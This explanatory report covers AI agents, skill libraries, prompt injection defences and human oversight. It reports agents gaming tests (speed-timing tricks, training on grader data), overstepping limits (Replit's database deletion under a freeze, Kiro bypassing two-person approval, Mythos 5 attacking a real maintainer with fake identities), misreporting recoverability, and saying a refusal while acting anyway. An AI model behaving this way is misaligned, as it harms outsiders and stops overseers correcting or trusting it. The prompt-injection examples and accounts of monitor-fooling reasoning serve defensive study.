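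An agent that games a measure may still have understood the goal. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings about its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives two examples from tests of AI research skills. In one, the model had to make training code run faster. It found a function that ran outside the timed section and moved the computation there, so the timed section contained only a quick lookup. In the other, it had to build a forecasting model, and it trained this model on the data the grader would use to test it.

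A check added to a skill can be weaker on a planning agent than on an executor. For example, a check might require a report's total to equal the sum of its receipts. If the taxi receipt is missing, an executor stops because it has no way to make the numbers agree, but a planning agent can change an amount so that they do. To be as strong on a planning agent, the check has to use information that the agent cannot alter, such as the card company's statement.

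### The Replit database

Replit's platform lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about as many companies.

Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent also told Lemkin that rolling back the database could not restore the data. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers database changes, so the agent was wrong about the platform it was running on.

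There is better evidence that the agent lost or disregarded a constraint than that it improvised harmfully. The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction, since nothing technical prevented the deletion. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after some database queries came back empty, which would make the deletion a case of improvisation. But a model writes such explanations after the event, and this agent had just given false information about recovery.

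Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced a separation between development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy for most apps. Replit previously set the limit in the agent's instructions, but an agent working through that copy doesn't have permission to delete the live records.

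The public record of this incident depends heavily on one user's posts, and a single incident can't show how often agents delete things they shouldn't. Later models do much better on tests. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time on a test of destructive actions in live systems, Claude Opus 4.6 8.2%, and Claude Mythos Preview 0.8%. Even at the lowest rate, a company whose agents met a thousand such situations would expect about eight failures.

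### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a more elaborate failure on 28 July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the conditions differed from those of public use.

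In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but noted that the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

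Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. UK AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agent's persistence with a very hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that no permitted solution existed, which would have given the agent a reason to look for one that wasn't permitted. But in other runs, the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still took unsanctioned actions. The instructions also didn't explicitly ban targeting outsiders, because such a ban hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models.

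A more innocent explanation is that the agent mistook real people for characters in the exercise, which would make this a misread goal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation, starting just before the agent submitted its code. During long runs, software condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary so that the model can keep going. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise.

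After about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary prohibiting the attack, and the model still attacked in three of 25 samples. It might have followed an instruction from the user more reliably than one in a summary, but a 12% failure rate is poor for such a plain prohibition.

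Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's reasoning "motivated reasoning". For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. Software that monitors an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble may accept the same bad arguments.

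The researchers also placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
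| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might find an attack that works, so a low rate of harm is more reassuring when the model also gives a good reason for not attacking.

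Even the good reasons need some caution, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect they were being tested for alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this suspicion. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently if the results were real.

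The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In September, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The Mythos 5.1 figure is about a hundred times the rate in the table above. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the rate for a task like filing expenses, and Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about tasks outside cybersecurity.

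But harmful improvisation does occur outside such tests. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure them into accepting it. A taught routine for submitting code would have ended with the submission, because nobody would have demonstrated what to do after a rejection.

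### Safety drift

Some agents recognise at the start that an action is wrong and then gradually proceed with it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, call this safety drift. They gave seven models tools to read files, write files and run code, and limited each run to ten turns. One request was to delete a patient's record "just for fun".

Six of the seven models refused in words, but four of them (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) then used their tools anyway. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the database several times, and finally tried to run code that would remove the record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3 refused and did nothing further. Mistral-7B neither objected nor acted.

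According to Yu and colleagues, this happens because a refusal is only text. Unless the software treats it as a signal to end the run, the loop prompts the model for another action, with the original request still there. The same weakness can affect harmless jobs. Llama-3.1 correctly calculated an average profit from a spreadsheet, then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns.

This was a small pilot study with older models, and its ten-turn runs were short by current standards. Each model attempted the deletion task once under the main procedure, and the scoring counted any tool use as a violation, even reading the file. The study shows that a refusal in a transcript doesn't prove the model took no action, but it can't show how common safety drift is in current agents.

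The UK AISI investigation is more relevant to longer runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support that claim. An agent can also drift when the history of its run is condensed. For example, if the summary omits an employee's rule about old drafts, the model will no longer see that rule.

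Yu and colleagues propose a separate software layer that compares each action with the agent's earlier statements and can end the run. When they tested it on their recorded failures, it flagged every unsafe action before the first change to a file. This was an easy test, however, because the layer reused the detection logic from the study's own scoring. The idea is still sound, since a rule stored outside the model isn't lost if the model's summary omits it.

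### Prompt injection

Unlike the failures above, prompt injection involves an attacker, who puts instructions in a web page, file or message so that an agent will follow them. For example, an attacker could add a line in tiny print to a taxi receipt, telling any AI that reads it to email the employee's card statement to a stranger. The attack can work because the model receives the employee's request and the receipt's text together and has no fully reliable way to tell which to obey.

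A literal macro is immune to this attack because it doesn't interpret text as instructions. A planning agent that can read receipts, open card statements and send email has all the capabilities the attack requires.

Training has made models harder to fool. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders more often than any other model tested in UK AISI's scenarios, so a model that resists a stranger's harmful instructions may still make harmful plans of its own.

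Benchmark results can also make a defence look stronger than it is if the attacks are fixed in advance. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Only What You've Signed Up For* that a real attacker can study the defence and adjust the wording until an attack gets through. This is a good reason to limit what an agent can do after it has read a hostile message, instead of relying on it to recognise one.

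### What fixed steps protect

One such limit is to settle the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this "plan-then-execute". For the expense report, the agent would commit to a list of steps before opening the first receipt: read the date and amount, enter them, attach the file, and submit the report to the manager. A taught routine gets the same protection because a person settled its steps before the receipt arrived.

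A little notation shows how far the protection goes. Let u be the user's request and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the untrusted texts that the agent reads along the way. An ordinary planning agent chooses its i-th action using everything it has seen so far:

aᵢ = f(u, d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

A hostile text can therefore influence every later action. If the steps are fixed first, each action splits into a tool tᵢ and the data xᵢ passed to it:

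tᵢ = gᵢ(u)

xᵢ = hᵢ(u, d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

The untrusted text is gone from the first line but is still in the second. The tiny print on the taxi receipt can't add an email to the plan, but if a model reads the amount, the print may cause it to report £900 instead of £19. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says, though not who receives it.

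For payments, the data can matter more than the order of the steps. Suppose the accounts clerk's routine opens an invoice, copies the account number and amount, and pays. If a fraudster sends a fake invoice, the routine will perform every step as approved and pay the fraudster. If a routine branches depending on the text it reads, an attacker may also be able to choose the branch, though only from those a person has approved.

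Protecting the data requires some record of where it came from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, describe a system called CaMeL that works in three parts:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but has no access to tools.
3. A special interpreter runs the program, keeps track of the source of each value, and checks the company's rules before each use of a tool.

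A rule might require the account number for a payment to come from the company's list of suppliers. CaMeL would then block the payment to the fraudster, even though every step was in the right order. Without such a rule, it would allow the payment. It also cannot detect a false amount if the invoice is an acceptable source for amounts.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-like tasks with and without prompt injections, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, against 84% for an undefended system. It therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the undefended system. This design handles some kinds of request poorly. If an employee types "do what Maria asks in her email", the first model can't write a program without knowing what the email contains, and letting it read the email would remove the protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the same trade-off for all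 their patterns, but they illustrate it with case studies instead of measuring it.

Cardei and colleagues restrict an agent's actions without fixing their order. Their system, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which start from a noisy sequence of text and refine all of it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. At each round of refinement, CoDA finds the parts of the draft that matter for security, such as the name of a tool or the recipient of a file. It then replaces the model's probabilities for those parts, x̂, with the closest distribution y that the policy permits:

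minimise D(y ‖ x̂), where y is in the permitted set F

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the simplest case, this means setting the probabilities of forbidden choices to zero and rescaling the others. Suppose the model gives a stranger's address a probability of 60%, Alice's 30% and Bob's 10%, and the policy permits only Alice and Bob. The new probabilities are 75% for Alice and 25% for Bob.

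When the researchers supplied ideal policies for each task, no attack succeeded, including attacks that adapted to the defence. In practice, a person or a model has to write the policy. A model that infers it from the user's request may make it too loose, which lets attacks through, or too strict, which blocks legitimate work. The method also doesn't check text that the policy leaves unrestricted, so a report sent to the right person could still contain a false figure.

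### When judgement prevents harm

These defences limit a planning agent's choices, but choice can also prevent harm. A macro taught to delete a patient's record will delete it whatever the reason. In the small study by Yu and colleagues, two of seven older models refused to delete the record and also left the data alone. The UK AISI scenarios instead tested whether an agent rejects a harmful plan that it thought of itself. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 almost always did, usually on the grounds that the plan was harmful or out of scope.

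Recovery from unexpected pop-ups is another advantage, but published results rarely isolate it. For example, the success rate of Microsoft's Instruction Agent reflects the whole system, including the demonstration the agent followed. A useful test would measure recovery on its own and score harmless and harmful pop-ups separately.

Suppose Cedar's April invoice shows a new bank account. A literal macro will retype the old number, which is wrong if the change is genuine and right only by chance if it's fraudulent. A routine that treats the account number as a parameter will pay whatever account the invoice shows. A planning agent could compare the invoice with earlier ones and ask the clerk about the difference. But it could also accept a note in the same email saying that Cedar has switched banks, even though a fraudster would write the same note.

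Public measurements of this ability seem to be lacking. A good trial would mix genuine changes, fraudulent changes and ordinary invoices, then count wrong payments and unnecessary questions. Checking bank details against the approved supplier list would take less work than using judgement and would catch every change. Judgement is more useful for problems that nobody thought to write a check for, such as an invoice with the correct bank details for repairs to a building that the company sold last year.

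## What happens when routines are collected into libraries?

A skill library is a collection of routines or skills that an agent chooses from. An office might start with a routine for expense reports and have forty routines a year later, covering invoices, customer records, meeting rooms and more. Carefully approving each routine doesn't determine which one the agent will pick for a given request, or what will happen when it uses several in a row.

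### How an agent finds a skill

Loading forty full sets of instructions for every request would be wasteful, so most libraries work in stages:

1. At the start, the model sees only the name and a short description of each skill.
2. When a request arrives, the model compares it with the descriptions and decides whether any skill applies. In a large library, a search program may first retrieve a shortlist.
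3. The software loads the full instructions of the chosen skill.
4. The agent follows the instructions, opening reference files or running scripts as needed. If the library holds taught routines, an executor runs the steps instead.

The second stage depends heavily on the descriptions. In *Using skills to accelerate OSS maintenance*, an account of work on OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, Sera (2026) calls the description part of the "routing contract" and advises fixing it before adding more code. A good description explains when to use the skill as well as what it does. For example, "Files an employee's own monthly expenses, not a contractor's" is more useful to the model than "Files expense reports" because it specifies whose expenses the skill covers. Sera's projects also have standing rules that make some skills compulsory, such as one that runs the tests whenever the code changes.

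### A sound routine for the wrong task

Suppose the library has one routine for employees' expenses and another for contractors'. An employee types "claim back Dana's hotel", and Dana is a contractor. The agent picks the employee routine, which uploads the receipt, confirms that the total is right, and sends the money to the employee who typed the request. Every check passes because the checks test whether the routine ran correctly, not whether it was the right routine. A check that the name on the receipt matches the payee would have caught the mistake.

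Agents also often fail to pick any skill. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave three open models 82 tasks along with the skills needed for each, then added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills. With no additions, the agents opened 73.6% of the skills they needed. With 1,000, they opened 27.4%, and in about half of the runs they opened none. When the same models only had to choose skills from the same library, without doing the task, they chose 73.9% of the right ones. They could therefore recognise most of the skills they needed, but often overlooked them while doing the task.

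An agent can fail to open many of the skills it needs and still solve almost as many tasks. In a smaller test by Liu and colleagues, the share of needed skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in three runs fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. That is reassuring if the skills are there only to help, but if a skill contains the company's approved procedure, an agent that doesn't open it is working from the goal alone, without the approved steps or checks.

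Choosing skills in a separate step before the work begins recovers much of the loss. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, this raised one model's success rate from 42.7% to 58.5%. But this step can leave out a skill that the agent later turns out to need.

Picking the wrong skill was rare in these tests, but none of the added skills duplicated a needed one. *Skill++* (2026) examined 200 errors in a growing library and found that a similar new skill had displaced the required one in 46.0% of them, while generic or redundant skills had crowded it out in another 41.5%. An office with separate routines for employees', contractors' and volunteers' expenses has this kind of overlap.

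Researchers disagree about how large a library can safely get. *Skill-Use* (2026) found a visible drop in performance at ten skills, mostly because agents failed to use any. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found a sharp decline at roughly 50 to 100 skills, but it tested older GPT models and artificial libraries. An office would learn more by testing whether its own agent opens the right routine for typical requests, and repeating the test whenever someone adds a routine.

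### Why approving the parts doesn't approve the whole

Forty routines can be run in 1,600 ordered pairs (40²) or 64,000 ordered triples (40³), including those that repeat a routine. Someone who has approved all forty may not have considered any of these sequences.

Take two routines. "Export customer list" saves the list to the company's own drive, so it seems harmless. "Email the attached file" sends a file to a chosen address, which also seems harmless, since staff send out brochures every day. There are four ways to run two of them in a row:

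| First routine | Second routine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Export customer list | Export customer list | Two copies on the company's drive |
| Email the attached file | Email the attached file | Two brochures go out |
| Email the attached file | Export customer list | A brochure goes out and the list stays in |
| Export customer list | Email the attached file | The customer list can leave the company |

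Now a sales assistant asks the agent to "send the printers what they need for the Christmas cards". The agent exports the list, including phone numbers and purchase histories, and emails it to the printers. There is no attacker, and both routines work as intended. The person who approved the export routine assumed the file would stay on the drive, and the person who approved the email routine assumed a human would choose the attachment.

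*Runaway Reaction* (2026) states the problem formally. Let G(s) be the set of all ordered arrangements of a skill's capabilities, using each capability at most once. For two skills A and B and their combination A ⊕ B,

G(A) ∪ G(B) ⊆ G(A ⊕ B)

Two safe skills can be unsafe in combination, because the combination contains arrangements that neither skill has alone. If every arrangement in the combination is safe, however, both skills are safe too. For example, the export routine can read customer data and save a file, which gives it four possible arrangements. The email routine can attach a file and send it, so it also has four. Together they have 64, of which 56 are new. Most of the new ones are pointless, but one leaks the customer data.

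Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how common such pairs are on ClawHub, a public registry of skills. They listed eight capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over a network, and ten combinations that a cautious policy would forbid. Of 1,520 skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination on their own. These 651 form 211,575 pairs, and software flagged 22.25% of them. After a human audit of 200 flagged cases, the researchers judged that only about 18% of the flags were real risks, and they project that about 4% of all pairs are risky. At that rate, forty routines, which form 780 pairs, would include about 30 risky ones. An office's own routines could easily be safer or more dangerous than a public registry's.

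A risky pair of skills doesn't always lead to harm. When Wang and colleagues openly asked models to carry out a forbidden combination, Claude Haiku 4.5 went ahead in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped partway, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test, compliance was highest with no skills installed, presumably because the agent's ordinary tools were enough for the task.

Combining skills matters more when nobody explicitly asks for the harm. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested pairs in which one skill finds a target and the other can act on it. Agents took harmful actions in 0% of runs with only the first skill and 1.4% with only the second. With both, the rate exceeded 90% for DeepSeek-V4 and was also high for GPT-5.5, but was lower for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

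Nobody can review 64,000 triples by hand, but a single rule can cover them all if it applies to the data instead of the routines. A ban on "export, then email" would miss "export, compress, email". A rule that nothing derived from the customer list may be sent to an outside address would block both, if the software tracks where each file came from, as CaMeL does with values.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

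Users taught the routines in Halbert's and Cypher's systems. Voyager (2023), an agent that played the video game Minecraft, instead wrote small programs and saved the ones that worked. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) extracted reusable procedures from an agent's earlier runs on websites. By 2026, Anthropic offered a skill for writing skills, so a library could grow without anyone demonstrating a routine.

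In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such skills are as useful as human-curated ones. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including office work, finance and natural science, and uses automated tests to grade each result as a pass or fail. Eighteen combinations of model and agent software attempted every task three times with human-curated skills and three times without. The curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

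Three of the combinations also wrote their own skills. One session studied the task and wrote the skills without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent software and model | No skills | Agent-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

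The agents did worse with their own skills than with none, and bad advice was only part of the reason. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI transcripts that the researchers checked, the agent never opened the new skills. In at least one Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the effort meant for the task. Some skills also contained confident mistakes. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, the agent's skill left out a cross-check that the human version included, and its limits were too loose to catch its implausible output. The clearest success was a skill that amounted to an answer key for one task.

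This experiment provides little evidence about agents that learn from experience, because the instructions for the writing session were not to solve the task first. Voyager's programs had worked at least once. In the Work2Skill tests, a model wrote skills from human demonstrations, and those skills did raise scores. The important difference seems to be whether the author, human or machine, has a successful attempt to draw on.

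*SoK* (2026) reports that agent-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. But the tasks and models have changed since, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores across versions.

Human-curated skills also lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Sometimes the skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would do, replaced a better approach that the model already knew, or led the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four fewer successes in 54 runs, so some of the 13 drops may be due to chance. In the earlier version, the pass rate fell on 16 of 84 tasks, in one case by 39.3 points.

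The average gain is probably close to a best case. The organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the benchmark's skills scored 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit shrank when agents had to pick out the curated skills from among distractors or search for them among 34,000 skills.

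### What auditors found in public collections

Many libraries also include skills from strangers. The directory skills.sh offered 86,800 skills in March 2026 (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Context Matters*) and over 1.3 million by 18 October (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Skill or Threat?*).

Audits of these collections give very different figures, partly because they count different things. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, such as a password written into its instructions, while a malicious skill is intended to cause harm. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted malice, carelessness and risky patterns together because its scanner couldn't reliably tell them apart. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, confirmed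 malicious skills by hand.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran suspicious skills in isolated containers with fake passwords, then manually reviewed those that misbehaved. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) also combined test runs with manual review, and *MalSkills* (2026) describes a manual review of everything its scanner flagged. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, instead reports ClawHub's own automated verdicts.

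| Audit | Skills examined | Share with a warning | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 26.1% vulnerable, including 5.2% with high severity | Not counted separately |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 13.4% with a critical issue | 76 confirmed (1.9%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4.4% suspicious | 157 confirmed (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 0.4% flagged | 400 confirmed (0.27%) |
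| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 3.7% flagged | 627 confirmed (0.95%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 37.8% suspicious | 206 by automated verdict (0.31%) |

The confirmed figures are minimums, since the Snyk team didn't have time to review every flagged skill and a test run can miss harmful behaviour. They also count listings, not installations. Malicious publishers often upload in bulk, and one was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 cases. Registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. Of the 627 skills confirmed from an April snapshot of ClawHub, only 23 were still identifiable there in mid-July.

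The warnings, however, greatly overstate how many skills are malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two tools had flagged and compared each skill with the software project around it. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This doesn't prove that the rest were harmless, because an attacker can build a respectable-looking project.

Scanners also rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues found that, of the ClawHub skills flagged by at least one of three scanners, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 0.69% of the whole collection. Different vocabulary doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues translated four scanners' reports on 386 skills into common terms, and 79.9% of the reported problems still appeared in only one scanner's reports. A company will lose many useful skills if it blocks every flagged one, but will block almost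 nothing if it waits for all the scanners to agree.

### Defences and their limits

Review before publication catches some malicious skills but misses others. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) also points out that reviewing skills one at a time can't establish that a user's combination of them is safe. It suggests analysing the whole installed set and controlling how skills interact while they run.

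Signing lets software verify who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills in seven abandoned projects that a stranger could have taken over by registering the old account name. A signature would expose such a takeover, because the stranger wouldn't have the original publisher's key, but it wouldn't expose a publisher who was malicious from the start. In May 2026, signing on ClawHub was still a proposal.

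Version pinning means keeping the exact version that someone reviewed. This prevents a harmful update from arriving unnoticed, but it also preserves old security flaws and outdated information, such as the mileage rate in an expense skill. Pinning does not help if a skill fetches new instructions from a website each time it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills had dependencies of this general kind, which a reviewer cannot verify in advance.

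A skill can also declare the permissions it needs, such as reading files or running commands, but these declarations limit the skill only if software outside the model enforces them. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a "consent gap", in which a skill keeps broad access without further prompts after a user approves it once. They call for permissions tied to specific capabilities. Such permissions still would not stop the customer list from leaking if the software checked each routine separately, because the export routine needs customer data and the email routine needs to send messages to outside addresses.

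### When a library becomes a general agent

Whether a library of routines amounts to a general agent depends much more on who chooses the sequence than on the library's size. Forty routines that only display reports to the employee cannot send or spend anything, whatever order they run in. If a person picks each routine from a menu and looks at the result before starting the next, the library is still a set of narrow tools. But a model that picks the routines and passes the output of one to another is planning, only with larger steps. With forty routines and ten steps, the model has about 10¹⁶ possible sequences, far too many for anyone to review.

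A single broad routine, such as "run this command" or "fill in any web form", can have the same effect in a much smaller library. Letting the agent write new skills and use them without approval can too, because the approved list then no longer limits what the agent can do.

A company can test its library by asking the people who approved the routines to list every way money or customer data could leave the company. If they can't do this from the approvals alone, the library is in effect a general agent and needs the same limits on permissions and data as any other planning agent.

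## How much human attention does each kind need?

Limits on permissions and data reduce the harm an agent can do, but people still have to notice when it makes a mistake within those limits. They can oversee it in four main ways, which differ mostly in when the person looks:

| Way of overseeing | What it can catch in an expense report | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A wrong total, just before the agent presses Submit | When the harm comes from several actions that each looked fine |
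| Reviewing a routine once | A step that uploads every PDF in the folder | When the site or the company's rules have changed since the review |
| Watching a run and stepping in | The agent searching the employee's private email | When the agent acts faster than the person can react |
| Auditing afterwards | The same taxi receipt in March and April | When the agent has done something nobody can undo |

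Approving each action gives a person the chance to stop any harmful step, provided the agent can't get round the approval. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case involving Kiro, an Amazon agent that was supposed to fix a bug. Kiro was running with an engineer's high-level permissions and got round the rule that two people must approve any change to a live system. A cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours as a result. After analysing 695 documented incidents, the researchers concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does between the points where they get involved. The way a company sets up a model can therefore make it easier or harder for the user to step in. Lists of incidents omit the runs that went well, though, so they can't show which arrangement fails least often.

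A one-time review suits taught routines, because the executor will perform the same steps that the person read. The closest a person can come with a planning agent is to review its plan, but the agent can later depart from it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Many of the developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. They rarely watched their agents work. They mostly reviewed the finished code, and felt they had to review all of it again whenever the agent revised it.

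Watching works only if the person can react in time. GPA finished its trial tasks in 34 seconds on average, which leaves a second or two to notice a wrong click and stop the next one. Audits come later but can reveal patterns across many runs. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) proposes measuring how much each automated routine's behaviour varies, so that maintainers of a large collection can find the problematic ones. This measure would miss a routine that makes the same mistake every time.

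### How people approve in practice

The most detailed data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. By default, it originally asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%.

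A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are probably for harmless commands. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers coding work and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

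An automated check, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six commands that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a careful owner of a live system would probably do better than they did. Anthropic also published the comparison to support its decision to make the automated check the default. In the earlier post, Anthropic said the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, because it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

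People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some users probably reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they spotted a danger, but they are still reading the plans. This is a reason to ask people fewer, bigger questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how often people turn off approval requests. Its comparisons by experience cover people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent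 starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible for programming, where a person can run the code to see whether it works. However, experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of this shows how often users stepped in before a mistake did harm.

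The same study covers nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. An AI model made these estimates and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. If software could reliably pick those out for approval, a person would have to consider eight requests per thousand actions.

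Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action. The experiment with the paid testers supports this advice, but Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents stop less often.

### How standing approvals accumulate

A user who tires of approving the same kind of action can give a standing approval, which covers later actions of that kind. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

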